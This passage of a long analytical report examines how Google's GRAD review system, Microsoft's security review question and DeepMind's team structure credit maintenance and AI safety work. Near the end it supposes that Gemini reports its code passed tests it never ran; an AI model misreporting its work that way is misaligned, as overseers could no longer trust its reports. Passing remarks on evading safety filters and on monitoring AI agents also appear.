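| Promotions | Twice a year | Twice a year, in March and September |
| Who proposes a candidate | Engineers could nominate themselves | Usually the manager, though technical staff can nominate themselves |
| Who writes the main case | The candidate, at least at senior levels | The manager |
| Who reads colleagues' feedback | The committee | The manager, who summarises it for the committee |
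| Who decides | A committee from outside the team | A committee that includes the manager |

Taro describes the same procedure for every level. Managers had probably been writing junior engineers' promotion cases for some years, so the 2022 change would have mattered most for engineers seeking L6 or above.

Self-nomination still exists, but in a weaker form. In 2023, technical staff could nominate themselves from 6 to 8 March, and Google announced the window on the day it opened. Engineers who nominate themselves still need their manager to write the assessment, so Taro advises getting the manager's agreement first.

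Nomination by managers could help people who hesitate to put themselves forward, as many of Google's women engineers once did. But a biased manager can overlook them, and a three-day window is a poor safeguard against that.

GRAD brings back some of the dependence on managers that Bock wanted to avoid. The executive in Romero's article claims that after she complained about pay, her manager took high-profile work away from her and gave her vague criticism and middling ratings. No court has tested the claim, but a manager who controls an employee's assignments, feedback summary and promotion case could do a lot of damage this way.

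Having only one rating a year may add to the problem. An anonymous engineer who reviewed Google on Taro (2022) said the rating came from whichever team a person had been on longest, and that a manager could mark down someone who left before finishing the year's goals. The engineer called changing teams "effectively impossible". This is one unhappy person's opinion, written when GRAD was seven months old, but if it is even partly right, GRAD could also discourage engineers from launching something and leaving soon afterwards.

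### Changes to ratings and pay

Google has adjusted the system several times since it announced GRAD.

| When it became public | Change | When it applied |
|---|---|---|
| November–December 2022 | Expected share of low ratings rises from 2% to 6%; share in the top two grades falls from 27% to 22% | First full GRAD review |
| March 2023 | Fewer promotions to L6 and above | 2023 |
| April 2025 | More Outstanding Impact ratings, paid for partly by lower multipliers for Significant and Moderate Impact | Reviews at the end of 2025, pay in 2026 |
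| February 2026 | Managers count AI use in some reviews | 2026 |

The rise in low ratings caused the most alarm. In November 2022, The Information reported that Google had asked managers to put 6% of staff, roughly 10,000 people, in the low categories. Managers could withhold bonuses and stock from them or push them out. A New York Times story, which also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Google employees brace for a cost-cutting drive as anxiety mounts*, reported that Google expected 2% of staff to get Not Enough Impact and another 4% Moderate Impact.

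Perf had a single low category, with an expected share of 2%. GRAD's bottom grade has the same expected share, so the whole increase in low ratings comes from the new grade just above it, Moderate Impact. Taro warns that this grade can also lead to a performance improvement plan. Google told The New York Times that it hadn't made changes to increase the number of these plans.

The expected share of employees in the middle barely changed, from 71% to 72%. Google also said it would spend more on pay per person, and according to an internal document quoted by RetailWire in May 2022, most employees were expected to earn more than under Perf. At first, then, GRAD paid the middle group better but was less generous at both ends of the scale.

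A few months later, Google said in the March 2023 email that it was hiring more slowly and so planned fewer promotions into L6 and above. It wanted the number of people in senior roles to grow "in proportion to the growth of the company" (Hetzner, 2023, *Google middle managers hoping for a big promotion better think again*). Revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent company, had risen by only 1% in the last quarter of 2022, compared with 32% a year earlier. An activist investor was demanding lower costs, and Google had announced 12,000 job cuts in January.

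Google gave no numbers for the cut, so it could have been small. But it affected L6, the level where Bender thought maintenance counted most. With fewer places, an engineer whose case was good but hard to prove would probably have lost out to one with clearer evidence.

The 2025 change favored high performers. John Casey, Google's head of compensation, told staff that leaders could give more Outstanding Impact ratings and that managers would get a bigger discretionary budget for the best people rated Significant Impact. HR Grapevine's *Google boosts comp for top performers* reported that Google would fund this by "slightly reducing" the multipliers for Significant and Moderate Impact, though Casey said Significant Impact would still bring an above-target bonus. Allwork.Space reported that the change would start with the reviews at the end of 2025.

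As an example with invented multipliers, suppose 100 L5 engineers each have a target bonus of $32,000, Significant Impact pays 1.10 times the target, and Outstanding Impact pays 1.50 times. If leaders move five people from Significant to Outstanding, it costs an extra 5 × 0.40 = 2 target bonuses, or $64,000. If 67 people remain at Significant, cutting each of their multipliers by 2/67, or about 0.03, covers the cost.

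Each of those 67 people loses just under $1,000, and each of the five gains $12,800. The differences would be larger with stock included, but a promotion to L6 would still be worth far more.

### Quotas or guidance

Employees have argued for years about how strictly Google applies the expected shares. In December 2022, five workers and employee representatives in Switzerland wrote to the head of human resources that some managers had come under aggressive pressure "to apply a quota" for support check-ins. Google denied setting a quota and said it had asked leaders to explain to managers why the meetings mattered because almost nobody had used them at first. Rora, a consultancy, repeats an allegation that Google Cloud held many support check-ins just before the 2022 reviews because it was below its target. Employees warned that late had little time to improve.

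The Alphabet Workers Union claims on its campaign page, *Googlers for Job Security* (2026), that each rating can go to only a set percentage of workers. On 16 July 2026, union members brought a petition with 4,500 signatures to Google's headquarters. KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026) reported that they wanted an end to GRAD itself, which a software engineer at the rally described as a bell-curve system. TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* reported that Google has denied forcing particular distributions and says it judges people individually.

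Casey's email refers to "the ratings distribution guidance we give to leaders", so Google tells leaders roughly how many people should get each rating. Whether a leader with an unusually good group can ignore the guidance isn't public. A manager who doesn't know how much freedom they have may treat the guidance as a quota even if it isn't one.

Theory gives reason to doubt that relative ranking suits maintenance. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2026) models employees who work hard to be seen as talented, and names Google among the firms that have strengthened relative ranking since 2022. In the model, the best confidential ratings compare people with their peers when individual results are a good guide to talent, but reward them when the whole group does well if results are noisy, as they may be in maintenance.

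Maintenance results are usually noisy, since a quiet year can come from good work or good luck. Under the model, it would therefore be better to give a maintenance team some shared credit. But each person in the model has only one task, so it can't be used to predict how engineers would divide their time between maintaining and launching.

### Counting AI use

In 2025, Google's managers began asking people to show how they used AI at work. Employees predicted that AI use would count in their reviews, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Reportedly Told Its Staff to Use AI More*. By February 2026, two employees outside engineering had said their managers would consider it in GRAD, according to a Business Insider report relayed in People Matters' *Google increases pressure on employees to adopt AI*. Some sales staff had informal weekly quotas for using AI, and Google had added AI use to the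 job requirements of certain software engineers.

A Google spokesperson said managers have discretion over this, so it probably varies a lot from team to team. Counting AI use may be sensible if the aim is to get people past the effort of learning a new tool. But how often someone uses AI is easy to measure and a poor guide to whether it helped, which encourages people to game the count.

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines how a usage target can go wrong. A large medical-device company required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many employees' totals clustered at 200, and 31% of the queries were repeats or unrelated to work. The company then lowered the target to 100, in some branches before others, which let the researchers compare the branches.

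The lower target cut queries by 30%, and about 90% of that drop came from repeated or off-task queries. Useful queries hardly changed, and monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. Google's engineers have no known company-wide quota like this, so the closest comparison is with the sales staff and their weekly targets.

The requirement to demonstrate AI use could help or hurt maintenance. An engineer could use AI to fix a backlog of small bugs, as Maganti did during the fixit, or to build a prototype that looks better in a review. Nobody has published figures on which is more common.

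### Does GRAD treat maintenance better?

GRAD's most promising feature is that somebody on the committee has usually seen the work. In a case like Lynch's, the manager could tell the committee how much time the team used to lose to the old pipeline, even if nobody had recorded it. The manager can also agree in advance that repairing an old system is the engineer's main job for the year, which should make a good rating easier to justify.

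The rest of the committee still hears about the work second-hand and doesn't see the original feedback from colleagues. If an engineer on another team praises someone's repairs, the committee learns of it only if the manager includes it in the summary. Managers also need to persuade other managers, who have candidates of their own, and a launch is still quicker to explain than repairs.

Taro's list of promotion criteria does not mention maintenance but leaves some room for it. Engineers have to show business results, which should affect a project at L4, a team at L5 and a wider organisation at L6. They also have to solve ambiguous technical problems, anticipate future ones and show leadership, which can include looking after a team's health. Someone who has prevented outages for years could make a case for promotion under most of these criteria. But Taro also advises candidates to collect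 "clear artifacts", such as good design diagrams, so the case depends partly on documents.

A manager whose bosses want a launch this year has a reason to put it in everyone's plan, even if the manager thinks the old code needs work. Managers may also know less about each person's work than they used to. TechSpot reports that Google eliminated more than a third of its managers of small teams in 2025, and the people they managed presumably joined larger teams.

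Larger rewards and a greater risk of a low rating could undo some of the benefit. An extension of the earlier worked example shows how. As before, the engineer divides 24 weeks between launches (L) and maintenance (M), and p is the documented share. If the engineer cares about the company's benefit with a weight of 1 and about the review with a weight of k, they maximise:

(√L + √M) + k(√L + p√M) = (1 + k)√L + (1 + kp)√M

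The best split is then M/L = ((1 + kp)/(1 + k))². The table compares a committee that sees a quarter of the value of maintenance with one that sees half because the manager is present.

| Documented share (p) | Weight on the review (k) | Weeks on maintenance | Loss to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 6.7 | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8.6 | 1.0% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 4.8 | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.9% |

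If the manager's knowledge doubles p and nothing else changes, the engineer does nearly two more weeks of maintenance. If the review also matters twice as much, most of that gain disappears. If the manager knows no more than the old committee did, higher stakes lead the engineer to do less maintenance than under Perf.

Doubling k probably overstates the effect of the 2025 pay change, which cost most people a small part of their bonus. Fear of a low rating after the layoffs may have had a bigger effect. That fear may also make some engineers more careful with existing systems, since a bad outage is an easy reason to give someone a low rating.

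With only one rating a year, an engineer has more time to show that a repair worked. But the effects of neglect can take a couple of years to appear, so an annual rating could still reward a team that skipped maintenance.

No public evidence shows that maintenance has fared better since 2022. Most of the fall in technical debt came too early for GRAD to explain it. Maganti's promotion in 2025 is encouraging, but it is one case, and the record behind it included a launch.

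The public complaints about GRAD don't help much either, because the union's campaign is about quotas, layoffs and severance, and none of its demands concerns launches or maintenance. Perhaps the old grievance has faded because managers now give fairer credit, or people worried about losing their jobs may have stopped complaining about what it takes to get promoted.

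## What a performance review can see of safety work

Under GRAD, as under Perf, people need something to show for their work. Some safety work leaves nothing to show, because its successes are disasters that never happened. But safety staff also publish papers and release software, which a committee can see as easily as any other launch.

### The traces that safety work leaves

The table below sorts safety work by what it leaves behind. The last column is a rough guess at how much of each kind is documented. Nobody has measured these shares, so their order matters more than the numbers.

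| What the work leaves | What a reviewer can see | Who else claims credit | Likely documented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paper | The text, the authors' names, where it appeared and who cites it | Co-authors | High (0.8 or more) |
| A safeguard shipped in a product | A release date, a design document, a count of blocked requests | The product team and whoever runs the safeguard later | Fairly high (0.6–0.8) |
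| An evaluation run before release | A report with scores, perhaps a list of problems | The engineers who fixed the problems | Medium (0.3–0.6) |
| A release delayed or changed | Emails, meeting notes, a later launch date | The product team and the executive who decided | Low (0.1–0.3) |
| A harm that never happened | Nothing, unless a similar product without the precaution did harm | Everybody or nobody | Close to 0 |

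A paper is the easiest kind of safety work to credit. It has named authors, and experts outside the company have often reviewed it, so a committee doesn't have to take the candidate's word for its quality. Few launches get that kind of outside review. But the committee is judging the research, and a much-cited paper may not make any product safer, so its authors can get more credit than they should for how much the work helps the company.

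The people who work most closely on a product may have the least chance to publish, though. One practitioner interviewed for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) said that problems specific to one product may lack research merit, and that privacy rules can keep researchers from getting recognition for work that uses company data.

Releasing a safeguard, such as a filter that refuses requests for help with weapons, is a launch. The team can count the requests the filter blocks but can't tell how much harm it prevents, because some of the people it blocks mean no harm and nobody knows what the others would have done. People also look for ways around the filter, and the engineers who keep closing those gaps will find their work as hard to document as other maintenance.

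If a model passes an evaluation, such as a test of whether it helps people write malicious software, the test can look unnecessary in hindsight. If the model fails, the engineers who fix it get credit, while colleagues may mostly remember the evaluator for the delay. Designing a new evaluation is more like a launch than running an old one on the twentieth model.

A delayed release is much harder to take credit for. Everyone can see that the product came out three weeks late, but not the problem that the delay prevented. An executive usually decides to delay and the product team makes the changes, so the person who raised the concern may appear in the record only as the sender of an email. The colleagues who know most about what happened are the ones whose launch slipped, and under GRAD their feedback reaches the committee through a manager's summary.

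To get credit for preventing a harm, an engineer needs a comparison, like the one Du Pont made between plants with and without its maintenance programme. An AI company can make one for common harms by giving a new safeguard to half its users first and counting the abusive replies each half receives. This won't work for a rare disaster, which probably wouldn't happen in either half. The share of prevented harm that engineers can document is therefore lowest for some of the worst harms.

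Maintenance is a good comparison for the work at the bottom of the table, but not for the work at the top. In the earlier worked example, the engineer spent less time on work that was hard to show to a committee. Safety staff could react the same way without leaving safety work, by writing more papers and spending less time arguing about releases. The company could then end up with a productive safety team in which few people ever ask to delay a release. This is only what a simple model predicts, and many people go into safety work because they care about it, which would weaken the effect.

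### Fairness and Bard at Google

The best-known evidence from Google is an April 2023 Bloomberg investigation, reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former workers and saw internal documents. One former employee had asked to work on fairness in machine learning, which means reducing bias in a system's output. Managers routinely discouraged this and complained that it was getting in the way of the employee's "real work". The former employee said that it affected their performance review.

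This person seems to have wanted to work on fairness in addition to other duties, so the story doesn't show how Google reviewed people it had hired to work on fairness. It is also a single anonymous account, probably from 2021 or 2022, when Perf was ending.

People with official roles had a different problem. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher, said that working on ethical AI meant "you were literally hired to say, I don't think this is population-ready", which slowed everyone else down. Employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except for those in some sensitive areas and those run by Google Cloud. If a product team can skip the review, the reviewer has no work to take credit for until the team agrees to be slowed down.

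The investigation also covered Bard, the chatbot that Google released to the public in March 2023 in response to ChatGPT. In February, an employee posted an internal message, viewed by nearly 7,000 people, asking the company not to launch it. The next month, members of the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles submitted a risk evaluation in which they concluded that Bard could cause harm and wasn't ready. According to people familiar with the matter, Jen Gennai, who led the group, overruled them.

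Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited "experimental" launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority and it was still investing in the teams doing this work. Some employees thought Google had tested Bard enough and that it was safer than its rivals.

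In either version, the reviewers would have had trouble claiming credit. Their evaluation produced a document, but the launch went ahead. If their warnings led to the extra safeguards, they made Bard safer, but the senior leaders who approved the launch could also claim credit for that. If the leaders had delayed the launch, the reviewers could have cited the delay but not any harm it prevented.

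Google also scored products on their readiness for release. Products needed 100% on child safety, but Gennai suggested to staff that "80, 85 percent" might be enough on fairness. Scores help engineers document their work, since someone who raises a fairness score from 70 to 85 can cite the gain in a performance review. But the launch doesn't require raising it further to 95, so a manager in a hurry may see that work as wasted time.

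Even papers didn't always help. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi co-authored one while he was a research scientist at Google, arguing that large AI models can't be both robust and private. He said the company questioned his involvement under its name, so he listed only his academic post. He left in February 2023. Two years earlier, Google had forced out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, after a dispute over fairness in the company's AI research. A paper can document a large share of the work behind it, but that depends partly on whether the company likes the findings.

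The evidence above describes Google before it merged its AI laboratories, and there is little newer evidence. DIGIT reports that in March 2025 Google removed references to diversity and equity from its responsible-AI team's web page, but a change in public wording shows little about how employees' performance is reviewed. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025 and still named Google DeepMind among the laboratories that researchers need to examine.

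### What responsible-AI staff have told researchers

There is more evidence from other companies, most of it about "responsible AI", the industry's term for work on areas such as fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. This overlaps with safety work but focuses more on everyday harms and less on catastrophic ones.

Rakova's team interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven were volunteers who did the work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. One interviewee said many of the volunteers didn't know how to fit this work into their performance reviews. Most interviewees struggled to communicate their impact and said the available metrics didn't capture it. Their companies counted things like clicks and new users, so some interviewees tried to translate their work into those terms. Others argued that fixing a problem before a launch costs less than fixing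 it afterwards.

A few interviewees worked at companies that had begun to reward staff for educating colleagues or investigating possible problems. Rakova and colleagues excluded people whose jobs were purely research, who are the most likely to have papers to show. Credit is therefore probably less scarce for safety staff as a whole than the interviews suggest.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former AI ethics workers at technology companies. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. The paper does not name the companies, although one of the researchers worked at Google.

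Interviewees said that product teams were friendly until a recommendation threatened a launch date. The teams also wanted numerical evidence. One doctoral student, an intern at a large company, had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down to reduce harm. He never saw evidence that strong. He also had three bosses in three months, a problem similar to Lynch's.

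Ali's team concluded that promotions depend on meeting launch deadlines and improving metrics, which discourages people from looking into concerns that might stall a product. This is plausible, but it is their interpretation of how companies judge staff in general. They didn't compare the promotions of people who raised concerns with those of people who kept quiet.

Some interviewees had worked around the problem. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. This probably led to more fixes, but she may have received less credit for them, because a fix that everyone describes as a quality improvement looks like the product team's achievement.

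*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product management. The managers took low-effort steps, such as reviewing their own work or protecting private data, without any incentive from the company, but audits and delayed releases needed support from leadership. Some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely where leaders were committed and the company had clear principles, although this is a correlation between survey answers and doesn't prove that the leaders caused the difference.

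The ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed thought product managers had the power to delay a release, but the product managers thought they were only upholding standards their leaders had set. If each group believes the decision belongs to someone else, few people will push for a delay, and it will be unclear who deserves credit when one happens.

In more than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners or researchers mentioned that companies gave responsible AI less priority than other AI development. But the review also found progress. Before about 2022, people who documented their models' risks mostly did so on their own initiative and were rarely rewarded for it. Some more recent studies found that employers had made good documentation of model evaluations a performance target for certain staff, which motivated them to keep doing this laborious work.

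The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Most relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. People with a grievance may be more willing to be interviewed, and adding more studies with the same bias doesn't remove it. Most of the studies also predate the boom in generative AI or ignore it. They are good evidence that the complaint is common, but they can't show how much responsible-AI work hurts anyone's pay or chances of promotion.

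### Microsoft's security question

If reviewers overlook a kind of work, one remedy is to make everyone report on it. Microsoft tried this with computer security, where success is just as hard to see.

Microsoft acted after very visible security failures. In 2023, according to GeekWire, a Chinese hacking group is believed to have broken into the mailboxes of more than 500 people and 22 organisations, including senior US officials. In January 2024, Microsoft revealed that Russian hackers had got into its executives' email. That April the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, called the company's security culture "inadequate" and said senior leaders should be held accountable for fixing it.

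Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2024), cited the board's findings in a memo to staff, *Prioritizing security above all else*. He told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, even if that meant holding back new features or support for older systems. This ranked security above some maintenance as well as above launches. In June, the company's president, Brad Smith (2024), told Congress in *Microsoft's Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection* that security would become part of performance reviews across the company.

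Microsoft employees and managers hold reviews called "Connects", usually two or three times a year. From August 2024, each employee had to set a "Security Core Priority", which had a common part for everyone and an optional part for the employee's own role. Employees then discussed their progress with their manager, and the review form included a question about the impact of their actions on Microsoft's security.

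Priorities and reviews affect bonuses, but Microsoft didn't specify how much security would count. It was clearer about senior leaders. Its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) says that their pay was now tied to security performance.

Microsoft removed the dedicated security question in November 2025, about 15 months after introducing it, when it simplified its reviews. It also removed a similar question about diversity, according to a Verge report reposted as Digitpatrox's *Microsoft is quietly walking back its diversity efforts*. Employees now set goals, at least one of which must be about security. People Matters' *Microsoft updates policy, removes DEI from required employee assessment areas* reports that diversity is no longer mandatory at all. Security is still required, but the requirement is weaker because employees no longer have to account separately for what they did about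 it.

Microsoft has done a lot of security work since 2024. By July 2026 it had retired 1.4 million unused apps and removed public access from more than 732,000 resources, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026). Google's engineers found this kind of clean-up hard to present to a promotion committee. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives of its Secure Future Initiative as having reached their targets, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress.

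But the review question may have had little to do with these results. Microsoft had also assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the programme, and people whose main job is security would probably have retired the apps even without that question. Practical 365, a site about Microsoft's software, found it hard to tell from outside whether the programme as a whole was working, let alone one part of it.

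The evidence on attitudes is even weaker. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* reports that engineers' sentiment about security had risen by nine points since February 2024. That was six months before the review question existed and one month after Microsoft disclosed the Russian break-in, so some of the rise may have come from the shock of the break-in.

One anecdote suggests that the question didn't always change what happened at a launch. In 2025, while the question was still on everyone's form, Microsoft added an AI coding model from Elon Musk's company to GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant. An anonymous employee told The Verge that the model had gone out with "a rushed security review" and an unwilling engineering team. This is only one complaint, but Nadella's memo was meant to settle this kind of conflict between a launch and a precaution.

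### Gaming a counted duty

Kathleen Hogan, then Microsoft's head of human resources, promised staff in a memo that the security priority was "not a check-the-box compliance exercise". She had reason to worry that it would become one, because almost any employee can write a sentence about security twice a year, and someone who designs marketing slides may have little to report beyond a completed course.

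Companies can also easily count course attendance. Microsoft's figure for security culture in July 2026 was that more than 99% of full-time employees had finished a mandatory training course, which shows only that they completed it. Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* reported in 2025 that 50,000 employees had taken part in the company's security academy. That is a better sign of interest if participation was voluntary, but it is still a count of attendance.

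Microsoft's older diversity requirement drew the same suspicion. Fortune (2023) reported that every employee had to set a diversity-related development goal in annual reviews. An employee who supported the company's diversity efforts told The Verge that the requirement had seemed "completely insincere and performative".

The same could happen with safety work, and Deng and colleagues describe cases that come close. In one study they reviewed, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used selected metrics to argue that a model was fair. Practitioners in other studies feared that documentation was becoming a formality, partly because nobody gave them time to do it properly.

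If a company counted evaluations, staff could run many easy ones, and if it counted reported risks, they could split one serious risk into five small ones. Counting delays would be worse, because it would reward people for holding up products that were ready. In the multitask model, each of these policies would raise the reward for a measure without making it a better guide to the work.

A manager could instead ask what changed because of an evaluation or a warning, and why. Deng and colleagues similarly recommend that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on known risks, rather than have them fill in rigid templates. The answers are harder to fake than a count, but only someone who knows the work can judge them. If that person is also responsible for getting the product out on time, as some managers are, the safety worker is asking for credit from someone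 whose own review may have suffered because the safety work delayed the launch.

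## Safety staff at Google DeepMind

A safety researcher runs Google DeepMind's main technical safety team, so its members don't usually depend on a product manager for credit. But managers a little higher up are also in charge of releasing Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Google has reorganised its safety staff several times since 2023, which may have changed who judges their work.

### The teams and their leaders

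Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. For years it ran DeepMind separately from Google Brain, an AI group in its own research division, until it merged the two in April 2023. Fortune (2023) saw the merger as a sign that DeepMind would work more closely with the rest of Alphabet. Alphabet had just stopped counting DeepMind among its "Other Bets", a group of businesses with less immediate impact, because the rest of the company was using DeepMind's technology.

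The DeepMind team that works most directly on preventing disasters is AGI Safety and Alignment. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can match people at most intellectual work. The team studies how AGI could cause severe harm and develops ways to prevent that harm, such as monitoring what AI agents do. DeepMind has had a team like this since 2016.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher since 2017, leads the team. He described how it works in an interview with podcaster Rob Wiblin, recorded in December 2025. His manager at the time was Anca Dragan, who started as DeepMind's head of safety and later became co-leader of Gemini's post-training, the stage when engineers teach a model to follow instructions and behave well. Neel Nanda runs the group that studies what happens inside models. He told Wiblin in a separate interview that he joined as a researcher and took over when the group's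 leader stepped down.

Other staff work on what Google calls responsible AI. In 2024, the company moved the responsible-AI teams in its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. It had recently moved other responsibility teams into a central Trust and Safety group.

Two years later, Google reversed part of this. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that a responsibility team of about 90 people would move from DeepMind to global affairs in early September, closer to the company's lobbying and policy work. Some of them had probably joined DeepMind in the 2024 move. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported fears that the team would lose access and independence and find it harder to detect threats.

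DeepMind's leadership changed the same month. On 5 August, its co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president and now reports to Sundar Pichai. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app, but did not mention the safety teams.

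*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that engineers at DeepMind said the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in California and cost the laboratory some of its independence. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. Hassabis will still advise Kavukcuoglu but no longer runs the laboratory day to day. If he was protecting the safety teams' staffing or time, he is now less able to do so.

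### Who decides their promotions

It is not publicly known whether GRAD covers DeepMind's safety staff, though it probably covers at least some of them. Those who came from Google Brain were already working inside Google when GRAD replaced Perf in May 2022, eleven months before Brain and DeepMind merged. DeepMind was more separate then and could have had its own levels and reviews. After the merger, Google might have moved everyone onto one system or kept two. The promise of "research autonomy" doesn't resolve the question, because a laboratory can choose its own research and still use its parent company's review system.

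If GRAD applies, a researcher's manager writes the case for promotion and sits on the committee that decides it. For someone in Nanda's group, that manager would presumably be Nanda or another safety researcher, who would understand the work far better than the strangers who read Michael Lynch's packets did. The decision would also depend on the rest of the committee, and nobody outside Google knows whether its other members would be safety managers or people who work mainly on Gemini.

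Dragan's two roles could help or hurt safety work. A manager with influence over Gemini's training can get a safety fix into the product, which greatly helps the person who wrote it. But that manager presumably also has to worry about the release date. Kavukcuoglu has the same conflict on a larger scale.

The 90 people in global affairs may have the opposite problem. Their new managers have less reason to mind a delayed model, but they probably know less about how models work, so they may find it harder to explain to a committee why a particular warning was important.

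### Credit for papers

Papers are normally the easiest safety work to get credit for, but Google has made some harder to publish. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and extra bureaucracy intended to protect the company's lead in AI.

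Some generative AI papers also had to wait six months if the company considered them strategically sensitive, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). The rules especially affected research that could give away valuable techniques or expose weaknesses in products. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to outside research.

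Much of safety and security research consists of exposing weaknesses. A paper on how to trick Gemini into giving dangerous advice could help every AI company, but it would embarrass Google. This rule may therefore have hurt safety staff more than researchers who make models faster or cheaper, although those researchers' papers are more likely to contain valuable techniques.

Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI systems, had left a month before the Financial Times report. Carlini (2025) says in *Career Update* that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he kept publishing only by pushing papers through regardless of the rules, though outsiders might have thought he was "publishing just fine". Someone hoping for a first promotion, without a well-known researcher's reputation and other job offers, probably can't risk that.

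A six-month wait can also clash with the review calendar. If a researcher finishes a paper in October and DeepMind holds it until April, the paper misses both the annual review, which runs from December to March, and the March promotion round. Committee members could still read it as Google employees, but it would be no better as evidence than an internal memo, because they wouldn't know what outside experts thought of it or whether anyone was using it.

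The wait may harm a researcher's prospects elsewhere more than their chances of promotion at Google, because other employers can't read the paper until it is published. Many researchers also care more about their standing in the field than about reaching L6.

A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who had joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". The engineer was talking about DeepMind in general, and the complaint was about the kind of work people had to do, not how the company rewarded it.

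In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, according to Zeki Data, a firm that tracks AI hiring. The ratio had fallen to about two to one by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. But it also coincided with rival companies offering large sums of money and shares that could rise sharply in value when the companies went public. Zeki's figures cover all technical staff, so they don't show whether safety researchers left at a higher rate than others.

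There is also evidence that safety staff could still publish a lot. By Shah's rough count, DeepMind and Anthropic published similar numbers of AGI safety papers in 2023 and 2024, although Anthropic probably had a much larger safety team. Those years came before the Financial Times report but overlap with the period Carlini complained about. Shah has an interest in making his team look productive, but readers can check his count against the published papers.

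His staff could also build a record by supervising outside researchers. In one year, about ten of them supervised some 50 researchers, and this work produced around 25 papers. Supervising people looks like leadership, which Google expects from L5 upwards, but it is unclear how much a promotion committee would value leading people who don't work for the company.

### Credit for changes to Gemini

Shah told Wiblin that over the previous year or two, his team had come to need more people who want to "do the obvious thing and land it", meaning get it into the product, and fewer who want to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. Software engineering therefore matters more than it used to, though Shah still values research judgement, partly because someone has to design good tests of whether a change works.

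Getting even an obvious change into Gemini is difficult because everyone who works on it is changing the same set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Google runs that one model for all its users. Shah estimates that the model has to meet about 100 requirements at once. These include following instructions, behaving safely, responding quickly and working in many languages. Engineers who adjust the model to improve one of these often make another worse, and they can't predict which.

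Shah gave the example of adding a set of training data in post-training. Engineers can do this fairly easily, but sometimes the new data makes the model worse at something unrelated and they have to remove it. Changes that involve several teams or slow down the model's replies are even harder to put in place. DeepMind can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time, however many good ideas its staff have.

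Filters outside the model are easier to change because engineers can target a particular problem without altering the weights. Shah thinks filters can't fix everything. They do help anyone with a review coming up, because the team can release a filter on its own schedule and count what it blocks.

Credit for a change also depends on who persuaded others to adopt it. Nanda told Wiblin that a few senior people deal with the rest of the organisation, while most safety staff support them by showing that a technique works, making it more efficient or writing the code. Busy decision-makers are more likely to accept a change if someone has already written the code.

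Under this arrangement, the people who approve the change may know only the senior colleague who argued for it, and not the engineer who wrote the code. GRAD would reduce that problem if the senior colleague was also the engineer's manager, who could tell the committee who wrote it.

Nanda made two other points that should help safety staff get credit. In his experience, nobody at a large company has the job of looking for everything it ought to be doing, so a safety improvement that no safety team pushes for may arrive very late or never. An engineer can reasonably cite this when asked whether the fix would have happened anyway. Nanda also thinks that good safety work usually makes a model more useful, for example by making it fabricate less, and product managers can see that kind of benefit without believing anything about AGI.

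### One safeguard from idea to release

Suppose an engineer on Shah's team notices that Gemini sometimes reports that code it wrote passed its tests when Gemini never ran them. The engineer has 24 weeks before the next promotion round. The numbers in the table are invented, but the obstacles are the kind Shah describes.

| Weeks | What happens | What the engineer could show if the project stopped here |
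|---|---|---|
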